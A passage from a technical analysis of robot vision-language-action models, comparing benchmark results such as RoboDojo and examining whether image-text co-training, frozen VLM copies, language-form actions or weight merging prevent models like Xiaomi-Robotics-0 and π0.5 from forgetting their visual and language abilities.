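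Sorting bricks by colour requires recognition, but a model could lose much of its VLM's knowledge and still do it. Colour is the one kind of knowledge that OpenVLA kept after robot training.

For a fair test, Xiaomi could have taken the robot-only variant, which it already had, post-trained it on the towel recordings and timed it in the same way. It could also have given both models an unfamiliar instruction.

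### A much harder benchmark

Chen, Chen and colleagues (July 2026) fine-tuned 30 robot models and compared them on 42 simulated tasks in *RoboDojo*, a benchmark that Xiaomi did not run itself. One of its five task categories, called Open, is especially relevant to language.

The fine-tuning data contains 100 demonstrations for each of 34 tasks, plus 100 more in cluttered scenes, and none for the eight Open tasks. The Open tasks need skills that appear in the demonstrations, but in new combinations or with new instructions. In one, the robot must pick up whichever object the instruction names. In another, it sees an incomplete equation and must add the missing number or operator. A VLM could probably name the missing number, so its knowledge ought to help with this sort of task.

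The table gives success rates, except in the last row, which gives the average score and also awards points for partial progress. The results for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 come from Xiaomi's paper on that model. StarVLA-α is a VLA that the researchers trained directly from the original Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, without a broad robot pre-training stage. The people in the table were experts who steered the simulated robot by remote control.

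| | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | π0.5 | StarVLA-α | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 5.56% | 8.17% | 2.33% | 17.00% | 87.83% |
| Precision | 4.58% | 5.50% | 4.33% | 18.83% | 64.00% |
| Long-Horizon | 6.92% | 14.67% | 6.50% | 23.67% | 74.25% |
| Memory | 3.67% | 4.56% | 2.44% | 6.56% | 74.33% |
| Open | 0.17% | 1.67% | 0.58% | 3.58% | 79.75% |
| Average success | 4.18% | 6.91% | 3.24% | 13.93% | 76.03% |
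| Average score (out of 100) | 6.93 | 11.41 | 6.40 | 20.07 | 80.42 |

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the sixth-best average score of the 30 models, but it succeeded in only 0.17% of its attempts at the Open tasks, compared with 1.67% for π0.5. The researchers trained most models three times and tested each copy 50 times on each of the eight Open tasks. That makes 1,200 attempts, so 0.17% is two successes and 1.67% is 20.

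People succeeded slightly more often on the Open tasks than on the other four categories, where they averaged about 75%. But Xiaomi-Robotics-0's success rate was about 30 times lower on Open tasks than its average on the other four, and π0.5's was about five times lower. The figure for Xiaomi-Robotics-0 is very rough because it is based on only two successes. Even so, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had more trouble with unfamiliar instructions than π0.5, despite its much better image-text scores.

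Xiaomi-Robotics-0 also performed poorly after visual changes. For half of the Generalization attempts, the researchers changed the background, lighting, clutter and target objects. Its score fell from 13.81 to 1.05, and π0.5's fell from 20.92 to 5.82. This drop contrasts with the encouraging results on CALVIN and SimplerEnv, though RoboDojo's scenes can contain up to 25 distracting objects.

Chen and colleagues also tested ten of the models on real robots, with 18 tasks and ten attempts at each. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 succeeded 7 times out of 180 and π0.5 succeeded 23 times. One task was taking apart a Lego structure, and Xiaomi-Robotics-0's pre-training data had included 338 hours of Lego disassembly. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 scored 0.7 points out of 100 on this task and never finished it, while π0.5 scored 14.8 and finished once. The robot, the cameras and the exact task all differed from Xiaomi's,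 and most of the other models scored zero.

### Why RoboDojo can't settle the question

These results don't show that image-text data is useless or harms the robot, because Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and π0.5 both trained on it. The two models also differ in their VLMs, robot data and designs. π0.5 may also have more image knowledge than its test scores suggest.

The researchers also fine-tuned Xiaomi-Robotics-0 for longer on the simulated tasks, for 100,000 steps compared with 60,000 for π0.5. Both models were trained on 256 samples per step, so Xiaomi's model went through the same demonstrations about 14 times and π0.5 about 8 times. The extra repetition could have made Xiaomi's model more specialized to the demonstrated tasks.

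The fine-tuning data also contained no general image-text samples, so Xiaomi's model may have lost the ability to solve an equation in words by the time it attempted the equation task.

StarVLA-α is a useful comparison because it started from the same VLM as Xiaomi-Robotics-0, with the VLM's image and language abilities intact. It succeeded in seven Open attempts, which is too close to two for the difference to mean much. Its average success rate was about one point lower than Xiaomi-Robotics-0's. Starting fine-tuning with an intact VLM was not enough to make the robot good at following new instructions.

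Poor physical control may hide differences in understanding. In a simple model, the robot succeeds only if it understands the task and carries out the movement correctly. If it carries out 5% of movements correctly, understanding 90% of tasks instead of 60% raises its success rate only from 3% to 4.5%. If it carries out 80% correctly, the same improvement in understanding raises its success rate from 48% to 72%.

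The RoboDojo results show signs of this. In a task where the robot must insert a thick card into a slot, many models failed to pass the card from one hand to the other but made the insertion movement anyway. Chen and colleagues attribute many failures on precise tasks to weak error correction rather than misunderstanding. Poor control can't explain everything, though, since most models did much worse on the Open tasks than on the rest.

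The successor model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, did better. It completed about 43 Open tasks out of 1,200, if Xiaomi ran the usual number of attempts. Both models trained on the same image-text dataset, so new image-text data cannot explain the gain. The gain more likely came from the much larger collection of action data, although Xiaomi also changed the training method.

### Training with and without image-text data

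A better way to answer the question is to train the same model twice, with and without image-text data, and compare how the robot acts. Wang, Li and colleagues at Alibaba did this in *Qwen-VLA* (May 2026), using a VLA built on Qwen3.5-4B, a newer VLM than the one Xiaomi used.

The researchers trained one version only on action data. For the other, they mixed in captions, questions about images, and exercises in locating objects. They tested both on four simulated benchmarks. *Rho* (Bagaria, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison made at Microsoft in September.

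| Model | Benchmark | Without image-text data | With image-text data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VLA | LIBERO | About the same | About the same | About 0 |
| Qwen-VLA | SimplerEnv, WidowX arm | About the same | About the same | About 0 |
| Qwen-VLA | RoboCasa-GR1 | 51.1% | 56.0% | +4.9 |
| Qwen-VLA | RoboTwin 2.0 | 81.8% | 86.4% | +4.6 |
| Rho, 20,000 fine-tuning steps | LIBERO | 94.3% | 96.3% | +2.0 |
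| Rho, 20,000 fine-tuning steps | RoboEval | 55.8% | 62.3% | +6.5 |
| Rho, 40,000 fine-tuning steps | RoboEval | 65.2% | 67.3% | +2.1 |

The two benchmarks on which Qwen-VLA improved are more varied than the other two. In RoboCasa-GR1, a humanoid robot does 24 kitchen tasks among many different objects, and RoboTwin has 50 tasks for a pair of robot arms. The researchers think these tasks depend more on recognising fine details and understanding multi-part instructions. In the other two benchmarks, a robot may be able to learn everything it needs from the demonstrations.

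A ceiling effect can explain the lack of a gain on LIBERO, but probably not on SimplerEnv. Qwen-VLA's success rates with the WidowX arm were mostly between 60% and 75% across its stages of development, which left plenty of room to improve. The demonstrations for that arm cover a narrow range of tasks, which fits the researchers' explanation better.

*Qwen-VLA* reports one success rate for each version, with no margin of error, so some of the difference could be chance. In another of its experiments, which compared three ways of representing different robots' actions, the RoboCasa results ranged only from 52.1% to 53.2%. This is a rough guide to how stable the figure is, but a gain of almost five points looks large by comparison.

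### What Rho adds

Rho is especially relevant because, like Xiaomi's model, it is trained on image-text data during broad pre-training but only on robot demonstrations during its final fine-tuning for a task. Any benefit from the image-text data therefore has to last through a stage in which the model is no longer trained to answer questions.

For this comparison, Bagaria and colleagues pre-trained two versions of the model, one with image-text data and one without, making about one pass through 15% of their robot data. They fine-tuned a third version directly from the VLM, without this pre-training. All three versions had the same fine-tuning data and number of fine-tuning steps.

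The benefit was larger early in fine-tuning. On RoboEval, a benchmark of eight two-armed tasks, the version with image-text data led by 6.5 points after 20,000 steps and by 2.1 points after 40,000. The version without any pre-training came last both times, scoring 54.2% and then 61.0%. Image-text data seems to have helped the model learn the tasks faster but to have only slightly improved how well it eventually did them.

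The gains on LIBERO varied in a similar way to Qwen-VLA's. After 20,000 steps, image-text data added about one point on the sets that vary the layout and the objects, but 3.0 points on the set that varies the goal and 3.3 on the set of long tasks. The researchers suggest that the data helps most when a robot has to connect an instruction to a scene and work through several stages.

The smaller lead on RoboEval, 2.1 points, is uncertain. The researchers ran the benchmark at least three times for each result, but this doesn't measure how much the scores would change if they repeated the pre-training. The scores also depended on the learning rate of the network that generates actions. Across four learning rates, the version with image-text data scored between 62.2% and 67.3% after 40,000 steps, and at three of them it did worse than the 65.2% reported for the version without image-text data.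 If a different rate would also have improved the version without image-text data, the real gap could be smaller or could disappear.

### Familiar rooms and unfamiliar objects

Physical Intelligence found a similar pattern when it removed web data from the training of π0.5. Overall performance did not change significantly, but the robot got worse at handling objects that were not in its robot data. An average over mostly familiar objects can hide this kind of benefit. For example, if web data raised success on unseen objects from 40% to 60%, and those objects made up a tenth of the test, the average would rise by only two percentage points.

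The results may differ because some tests go further beyond the robot recordings than others. Image-text data contains many more objects and phrases than the recordings do, so it should matter most in those tests. It may not matter at all on the towel task, which has many hours of demonstrations.

RoboDojo's Open tasks don't quite fit this explanation. They go well beyond the demonstrations, yet every model did badly on them, including several trained on image-text data. Understanding an instruction seems to help only if the robot can also find a suitable skill and carry it out.

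In demonstrations on a real two-armed robot, Qwen-VLA recognised objects that it could not always grasp. After its broad training, it recognised a toy duck and a pair of sunglasses and moved towards them when asked, though neither was in its manipulation data. It failed to get a stable grip on the duck in one trial but grasped it in others, and it could not get a stable grip on the thin, flat sunglasses. The researchers credit the image-text data for the recognition, but they did not run these trials with the action-only version, so the demonstrations do not test that explanation.

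### Robot data makes a bigger difference

The gains from image-text data are small compared with those from more robot data. For Xiaomi-Robotics-1, Xiaomi gave the same post-training to the original Qwen3-VL and to models it had first pre-trained on up to 20,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers. It then tested them all on four household jobs, such as tidying shoes and packing a bag, in rooms they had not seen.

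| Gripper recordings in pre-training | Success in new rooms |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% |

The model in the first row began with all of its VLM's abilities and still failed every attempt at the shoe task. The model trained on the most recordings succeeded 75% of the time. As *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* points out, the gains were largest on tasks with a lot of physical contact, which photographs and captions can't teach.

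Xiaomi also fine-tuned the older Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and π0.5 on four new jobs to compare them with Xiaomi-Robotics-1. The easiest was box packing, which relied most on language because it tests whether the robot can match instructions to several objects. All three models did fairly well at it, and with 144 hours of recordings across the four jobs, they succeeded every time. Loading laundry was much harder. With 36 hours of recordings, π0.5 had trouble opening the washing machine, and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 never completed the job despite its better image-text scores.

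Broad training also helped Qwen-VLA on a real robot. In tests with new colours, objects, positions, backgrounds and instructions, its average success rate was 76.9% with that training and 36.2% without it. The training combined robot recordings, videos of people, navigation and image-text data, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. The 40.7-point difference is much larger than a gain of about five points from image-text data.

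### Is it the abilities or the extra practice?

Even if training on image-text data clearly improved the robot's actions, that would not prove that keeping its old abilities helped, because the data could also have taught the model something new that is useful for control.

Rho may have acted better because its image-text data gave it practice at skills a robot needs, whether or not it could still read a chart or describe a photograph. The data came from two collections that concentrate on spatial questions, such as pointing to an object or to an empty space on a table. A robot that has to put a cup down needs to find an empty space too. The same explanation could apply to Xiaomi's data, which includes planning questions and point trajectories.

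The Qwen-VLA and Rho comparisons each give robot results for two versions of a model, but neither gives question-answering scores for those versions. Such scores would show whether the version that kept more of its image-text ability also acted better. It would be even more useful to test a third version whose image-text data covered only subjects unrelated to robots, such as charts and school science. If that version also acted better, the gain would be hard to attribute to extra spatial practice.

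In a more direct test of the abilities themselves, Aissi and colleagues had earlier restored most of π0.5's ability to answer questions about photographs, and the robot did no better on LIBERO. But LIBERO is too familiar and too easy to reveal much of a benefit. Repeating the experiment on RoboCasa or RoboTwin, where image-text data helped Qwen-VLA, would be a better test.

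## Does mixing data prevent forgetting in other models, and what else does?

Mixing image-text data into robot training has prevented forgetting much better in some models than in others. The sharpest contrast with Xiaomi's result is a test on the same base model, Qwen3-VL-4B, whose scores fell steeply even though image-text data made up half of the mix. Other developers have tried to prevent forgetting by blocking the action network's error signal from reaching the VLM, keeping a frozen copy of the original VLM, writing the robot's actions as ordinary language, or blending the original weights back in after training.

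### Where co-training comes from

Co-training goes back to RT-2, a robot model that Brohan, Brown and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2023. They wrote each robot action as a short string of numbers, so a VLM could produce it the way it produces a sentence. They could then train the model on both photographs paired with questions and camera images paired with movements, using next-token prediction for both.

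Brohan and colleagues kept training the model on web data so that the robot could handle objects and instructions missing from its own recordings. The paper's subtitle, "Vision-Language-Action Models Transfer Web Knowledge to Robotic Control", reflects this purpose.

Many later VLAs, including Xiaomi's, don't produce actions as text. Their image-text samples and robot samples have different kinds of error, so developers have to decide how much each should count. RT-2 used the same kind of error for both, so its success with mixed data doesn't guarantee that mixing will work for the newer designs.

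### The same base model, a different result

In January 2026, *TwinBrainVLA* reported how two Alibaba VLMs, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct and the older Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, changed during robot training. The researchers trained each model in two ways, once on robot data alone and once on a 1:1 mix of robot data and general questions about images. Throughout training, they tested the models on POPE, SEED-Bench, ScienceQA and MME, all of which Xiaomi also used.

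As described earlier, training on robot data alone cut Qwen3-VL's POPE score from 88.87% to 0.04%. The 1:1 mix also led to what the paper calls a precipitous decline. The paper plots the mix's scores but gives no final figure in the text. It concludes that co-training "merely mitigates the symptoms", which suggests that the mix did somewhat better than robot data alone.

This is hard to reconcile with Xiaomi's result, because Xiaomi used a much smaller share of image-text data and kept about 93% of the original average. Judging by the published details, though, the two teams trained the model very differently. *TwinBrainVLA* doesn't give the data or the length of its forgetting test, so except for the ratio, the right-hand column below uses the settings of its main simulated experiments.

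| | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | *TwinBrainVLA* |
|---|---|---|
| Image-text to robot data | 1:6 | 1:1 in the forgetting test |
| Image-text data | Over 80 million samples, partly from robot footage | General questions about images, amount not given |
| Robot data | About 200 million timesteps | Two public datasets, about 5.7 million timesteps |
| Weight updates | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Samples per update | 32,768 | 256 |
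| How the VLM learned actions | Choice Policies | Flow-matching errors from a new action network |

The figure of 5.7 million timesteps comes from *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which gives a count for the same two datasets. The paper is by researchers at Peking University, Tsinghua University and the company BeingBeyond.

### Possible reasons for the difference

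One possible explanation is that the VLM in the 1:1 test trained on less image-text data than Xiaomi's. With 256 samples per update, 40,000 updates make about 10 million draws, half of which would be image-text data. Xiaomi made up to 187 million image-text draws, about 37 times as many. Each of Xiaomi's updates also averaged over about 4,700 image-text samples, compared with 128, so the corrections to the VLM's language would have been much less noisy.

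The toy example from the first section shows how a model can do better with a smaller share of language data if it trains for longer. If language and actions are mixed 1:1 and training stops soon after the language weight peaks, the weight ends at 1.49 instead of 1. If they are mixed 1:6 and training lasts eight times as long, it ends at 1.19. The weight drifts further at first in the second run, but it has time to move back toward 1.

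The content of the data may matter as much as the amount. Some of Xiaomi's labels may already have resembled the base model's answers. Answers in older public datasets, by contrast, are often a word or two long, and training on them could change how Qwen3-VL responds even without any robot data. *TwinBrainVLA* itself notes that co-training requires careful selection of the question-answering data.

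A third possibility is that the action errors did more damage to the VLM in *TwinBrainVLA*. In its main experiments, the ordinary VLA used for comparison trains a new action network and the VLM together, and the network's errors pass into the VLM from the first update. Xiaomi attached only a few small layers to the VLM in step one, then froze the VLM before adding the DiT.

It is also unclear whether the 1:1 mix gave robot and image-text data equal influence on training. *TwinBrainVLA* built its training on StarVLA, an open codebase for developing VLAs. StarVLA's co-training program uses one batch of each kind of data per update, then multiplies the text error by an adjustable loss weight (*StarVLA*, 2026). *TwinBrainVLA* doesn't report the weight it used. At a weight of 0.1, the image-text data would have only a tenth of the influence the 1:1 ratio suggests.

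All four explanations are hypotheses, and more than one could be right. Training Qwen3-VL on the same questions without any robot data would show how much of the decline came from the questions. Repeating the 1:1 test with Xiaomi's Choice Policies would show whether the route of the action errors mattered.

### When mixing partly works

StarVLA also describes a less extreme result from ST4VLA, a study that Ye and colleagues built on StarVLA's code. They used RefCOCO-g, a relative of the RefCOCO test mentioned earlier, to measure how well a model could still draw a box around a described object. The score fell to nearly random within 20,000 updates when the model trained on robot data alone. Adding image-text data preserved part of the ability, but the score swung up and down during training.

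They then added two further measures: prompts about where things are during robot training, and a round of spatial training before it. *StarVLA* gives these results:

| Training | POPE | TextVQA | RefCOCO-g | Robot success, WidowX arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot data only | Not given | Not given | Nearly random | 54.7% |
| With image-text data | 78.0 | 20.5 | 47.1 | 61.1% |
| With spatial prompts as well | 84.6 | 28.4 | 68.1 | 67.4% |
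| With spatial training first as well | 86.2 | 28.6 | 71.2 | 73.2% |

A POPE score of 78 is well above the 50 that a model would get by always answering "yes", so plain mixing prevented a total collapse. The TextVQA score of 20.5 is much worse. The image-text data in this study consisted of object-locating exercises, which give a model little practice at reading signs and labels. *StarVLA* doesn't list the starting VLM's scores, so we can't tell how much of each ability survived, but the pattern suggests that a model keeps the abilities it practises much better than the rest.

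*StarVLA* suggests that the spatial measures helped because locating a cup and reaching for it may require similar changes to the weights, so training on one task interferes less with the other. By this account, the best image-text data for a robot model resembles the robot's work. Xiaomi's results also fit this explanation. Xiaomi made some of its image-text data from robot footage, and its VLM lost nothing measurable on ERQA, the test about physical scenes, but lost almost 18 points on charts.

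*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* provides scores from before and after mixed training. The researchers trained a two-billion-parameter version of InternVL-3.5, another open VLM, on 14.6 million image-text samples and 47.7 million robot timesteps. They gave the robot data a sampling weight of 8 and each of four groups of image-text data a weight of 0.5, for a 4:1 ratio of robot to image-text data.

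| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After | After, with one small image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbSpatial | Spatial relations | 60.2 | 57.5 | 52.4 |
| RefSpatial | Pointing to objects and free spaces | 6.0 | 29.5 | 7.5 |
| EgoPlan-Bench2 | Choosing the next step in a task | 33.4 | 32.0 | 32.0 |

The model lost 2.7 points on spatial relations and 1.4 on planning, while its pointing score rose almost fivefold. The training data included millions of pointing and locating exercises, so the model learned this skill during co-training rather than just retaining it. An average over the three tests would show a large gain and hide both losses.

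The last column shows a loss caused by low image resolution rather than forgetting. Many VLAs shrink each camera image to 224 by 224 pixels so that the robot can react quickly. When the researchers gave the trained model one such image instead of several detailed patches, it lost most of its new pointing ability, although its weights had not changed. A robot model can therefore do badly on a visual test because its input lacks detail, which more image-text training cannot restore.

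### Ratios and loss weights

The published recipes differ widely in how much image-text data they use and how strongly they count it.

| Training run | Image-text to robot data | Loss weight on text | Image-text scores afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* | 1:6 | Not reported | About 93% of the original average |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | 1:9 | 0.1 | None published |
| Rho, by Bagaria and colleagues | 1:9, counted in updates | 0.02 | None given for the comparison |
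| *TwinBrainVLA*, forgetting test | 1:1 | Not reported | Steep decline |
| *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* | 1:4 | Not reported | Two small losses, one large gain |

The 1:1 run had the worst reported result in the table, although it should have kept the most if the ratio decided the outcome. A developer therefore can't copy a ratio from one recipe and expect the same protection. The runs differ in many other ways, so this result doesn't mean that adding image-text data is harmful.

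The numbers in the ratio column don't all measure the same thing. Each of Rho's updates uses either image-text or robot data, and the ratio of image-text to robot updates is 1:9. Since an image-text update contains 384 samples and a robot update contains 3,072, the ratio in samples is 1:72.

The loss weight further reduces the influence of the image-text data. Each image-text update is weighted at 0.02, and there are nine robot updates at full weight for every one of these. If the two kinds of error produce changes of similar size, the image-text data has 1/450 of the robot data's influence.

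Yet Bagaria and colleagues also change the VLM very slowly. Its peak learning rate is 0.000001, a hundredth of the action network's and a tenth of the rate in *TwinBrainVLA*'s main experiments. A weak language signal may be enough to prevent forgetting when the robot data can change the VLM only slightly in each update. At a higher learning rate, the model could forget much more with the same 1:9 ratio and 0.02 loss weight. Xiaomi's published recipe for Xiaomi-Robotics-0 omits both the learning rate and the loss weight, so the 1:6 ratio is only part of what another developer would need to know.

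### Blocking the action network's errors

Driess, Springenberg and colleagues at Physical Intelligence proposed a method called knowledge insulation in 2025. It trains the VLM and the action network at the same time. The action network reads the VLM's features, but its errors don't change the VLM.

To see what this does, suppose the VLM has one weight, w, which it passes as a feature to the action network. The action network multiplies w by its own weight, v, to produce an action. The correct action is 3, so the error is ½(vw − 3)². Both weights start at 1.

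If the error can change both weights, both rise to the square root of 3, about 1.73. If it can change only the action network's weight, w stays at 1 and v rises to 3. The robot gets the correct action either way, but in the first case the VLM's feature has grown by 73%, and any answer that depended on its old value may now be wrong.

The example also shows why a new action network is especially risky. The slope of the error for w is (vw − 3)v, so the correction to the VLM depends on v. At the start of training, v is random, so the VLM's first corrections are partly random. This may explain why, as mentioned earlier, robots followed instructions less well when errors from an untrained action network could reach the VLM.

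As the shirt-folding test showed, the VLM still has to learn something about movement. In knowledge insulation, it is trained to predict actions as text-like tokens, and it is also trained on image-text data. Xiaomi uses Choice Policies instead of action tokens.

Blocking errors supplements co-training but can't fully replace it, because the action tokens also change the VLM's weights and could cause forgetting by themselves without image-text practice. The method also has two drawbacks. The VLM is partly trained on a form of action that the robot won't use, and, like Xiaomi's frozen VLM, it can't use the action network's errors to learn details missing from its features.

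Freezing the whole VLM is simpler, but whether it works better depends on the task. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that updating every weight of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 on a small set of new tasks caused severe forgetting, so the researchers froze its image encoder and language model. On the CALVIN benchmark, which has long chains of instructions, updating every weight gave better results.

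### Keeping a frozen copy

The researchers who found the steep decline concluded that one VLM should not have to both control the robot and keep its image and language abilities. Their model, TwinBrainVLA, contains two copies of Qwen3-VL-4B. The "left brain" stays frozen, and the "right brain" learns to control the robot.

Both copies process the camera images and the instruction. At each layer, the trainable copy compares its queries with two sets of stored keys, its own and the frozen copy's, and draws on the matching values from both. In the notation of *TwinBrainVLA*:

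K = [K_frozen ; K_trainable], V = [V_frozen ; V_trainable]

The semicolon means that one list follows the other. If the trainable copy's representation of an aubergine has become blurred but the frozen copy's is clear, the trainable copy can put more weight on the frozen one. The frozen copy takes no input from the trainable copy, so robot training can't affect it. An action network then generates movements from the trainable copy's features.

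This design preserves the original abilities completely, because the frozen copy gives exactly the same answers as before. It needs no image-text data, and the researchers trained it only on robot actions. But the frozen copy can't learn anything from robot footage, whereas Xiaomi hoped co-training would also improve its VLM's understanding of what a robot's cameras see.

The researchers tested several versions on SimplerEnv with the WidowX arm:

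| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| One Qwen3-VL-4B, trainable | 55.2% |
| One Qwen3-VL-8B, trainable | 56.3% |
| Two Qwen3-VL-4B copies, both trainable | 58.8% |
| Two Qwen3-VL-4B copies, one frozen | 64.5% |

The single 8B model did barely better than the single 4B one, so size alone doesn't explain the gain. Adding a second copy raised success by 3.6 points, and freezing that copy added another 5.7. This looks like good evidence that access to undamaged features helps a robot.

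But the comparison depends on a rather low baseline. *StarVLA* reports 65.3% on the same benchmark for a single Qwen3-VL-4B with the same type of action network, slightly more than the two-copy model. That result is an average of five full runs of the benchmark and comes from a version trained for 20,000 updates instead of 40,000. Stopping training at a good point may have helped as much as adding a second VLM.

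On RoboCasa-GR1, the two-copy model succeeded 54.6% of the time. Its researchers list 47.8% for the single-VLM design. *StarVLA* also gives that figure, but a later table in the same paper lists 52.8%, which would reduce the two-copy model's advantage from 6.8 points to 1.8.

In a small real-robot test, a robot trained on red, green and blue blocks had to pick up a yellow one. The two-copy model succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts and the single-VLM version in 9. When the robot had to put all the blocks in the box, the scores were 3 and 0. The model with the frozen copy did better on both tasks, but either difference could be due to chance.

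The drawback is that the robot's computer has to store two VLMs and run both for every action chunk. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 needs 80 milliseconds per chunk with one VLM, and adding a second VLM would use up much of the time that Xiaomi saved with its small DiT.

To reduce this overhead, the researchers trained a single VLM to imitate the internal features of the two-copy model. The single VLM succeeded 58.4% of the time, keeping about a third of the two-copy model's gain over the ordinary version. The researchers did not test whether it could still answer questions, and it has neither a frozen copy nor image-text training to protect that ability.

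### Writing actions as language

*Actions as Language*, the 2025 paper that reported the test scores given earlier for π0.5 and MolmoAct, attributes forgetting to the form of the robot data. Hancock, Wu and colleagues argue that motor commands look so different from the text a VLM learned from that learning to produce them requires large changes to its weights. Their method, VLM2VLA, instead describes the robot's movements in ordinary language, which a VLM can already write. For example, an action might become a sentence about moving the gripper forward a few centimetres.

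Because the new task is closer to the old one, they could use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which limits how the weights may change. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

W_new = W + BA

For example, a matrix with 2,560 rows and columns has about 6.6 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain about 82,000 numbers, or 1.25% as many. The correction can change the matrix in at most 16 independent directions, so the VLM has a good chance of keeping most of its abilities.

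Hancock and colleagues report that VLM2VLA kept its core abilities on question-answering tests without co-training on web data. It also followed instructions in several languages in trials on a real robot. *TwinBrainVLA* lists VLM2VLA among the methods that mix in general dialogue data and still suffer from forgetting. Aissi and colleagues describe it much more accurately as bringing the actions closer to language.

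The method's main drawbacks are that it is slow and imprecise. If each of two arms needs seven numbers per timestep, Xiaomi's one-second chunk of 30 actions would contain 420 numbers, and a model that writes one token at a time could not generate them quickly enough to control the arms. A sentence such as "move forward three centimetres" is much shorter, but it leaves out the small adjustments that folding a towel requires. The method suits slower tasks in which the robot has to understand an unusual request.

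### Blending the original weights back in

The methods so far protect a VLM's abilities during training, while merging restores them afterwards by combining the trained weights with the original ones. Aissi and colleagues merged PaliGemma and π0.5, as described in the first section, into a model that could both answer questions and control a robot. A plain average of a VLM and a VLA could not do both, so success depended on how the weights were combined.

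For each weight matrix, the researchers subtract PaliGemma's weights from π0.5's. The difference, Δ, contains everything that robot training changed. A standard method called singular value decomposition splits it into separate components, from the largest to the smallest:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component responds to one pattern in the matrix's input, v, and adds one pattern to its output, u, with strength σ. The merged matrix starts from PaliGemma's and adds back a chosen share, α, of each component:

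W_merged = W_PaliGemma + α₁σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + α₂σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Setting every α to 0 gives PaliGemma, and setting every α to 1 gives π0.5. For example, if robot training made two changes to a matrix, one of strength 4 that disrupts sentences and one of strength 1 that helps the robot grip, a single α of 0.5 would halve both. The harmful change would still be four times as strong as the helpful one. Using an α of 0 for the harmful change and 1 for the helpful one would remove the first and keep all of the second.

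To find the values of α, the researchers collected 5,000 observations from LIBERO and used π0.5's actions and PaliGemma's captions as targets. Training adjusted 381,605 values to match both targets and kept the roughly three billion original weights fixed. It also penalised differences between the merged model's outputs and the two models' usual outputs. Without the penalty for differing from PaliGemma, the caption score fell from 29.5 to 7.9, even though the captions were still targets. The whole process took about three hours on one NVIDIA H100.

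The researchers also tried learning a single α for each layer with the same training targets:

| Model | VQAv2 | Average LIBERO success |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 8.2% | 91% |
| Merged, one α per layer | 38.2% | 4% |
| Merged, one α per component | 48.7% | 90% |

Using one value per layer recovered much of the language ability but almost none of the robot skill. The changes that helped the robot were evidently mixed with those that hurt language in the same matrices, and only the finer division could separate them.

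The learned α averaged 0 for about the 200 largest components and as much as 0.8 for much smaller ones. The merged robot could therefore do without the biggest changes that robot training made to PaliGemma, but its skills depended on many small ones. When the researchers allowed only the 16 largest components to return, the robot failed every task. With 256 it succeeded 64% of the time, and it needed 1,024 to pass 90%.

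This may help explain why VLM2VLA changes the form of the actions before using LoRA. If ordinary robot actions require changes in about a thousand directions, a LoRA update limited to a few dozen could be too small. The comparison is only suggestive, because a model trained with LoRA from the start might find a solution that needs fewer directions than π0.5's.

Merging doesn't add to the robot's computing time, since the merged model is the same size as the original. But it reduces some robot skill on harder tasks. On three kitchen tasks from RoboCasa, π0.5's average success rate fell from 51% to 45%. Merging also worked less well on π0-FAST, which produces actions as tokens. π0-FAST's VQAv2 score rose only from 9.9% to 28.9%, and its average success rate fell from 80% to 71% on LIBERO and from 78% to 65% on RoboCasa. Aissi and colleagues suggest that π0-FAST is harder to repair because it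 uses the same output layer for words and actions.

The recovered knowledge may have come entirely from PaliGemma's weights, so the result doesn't prove that π0.5 had retained it. The source doesn't matter to someone who wants a robot that can answer questions, as long as the original VLM is available and has the same architecture.

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 meets both conditions, because the weights of Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct are public. Outsiders could try to recover the points it lost on charts and school science without repeating Xiaomi's training. They would have to check the robot's movements as carefully as the model's answers, because the DiT was trained on the features of Xiaomi's VLM, and every weight restored from Qwen3-VL would slightly change those features.
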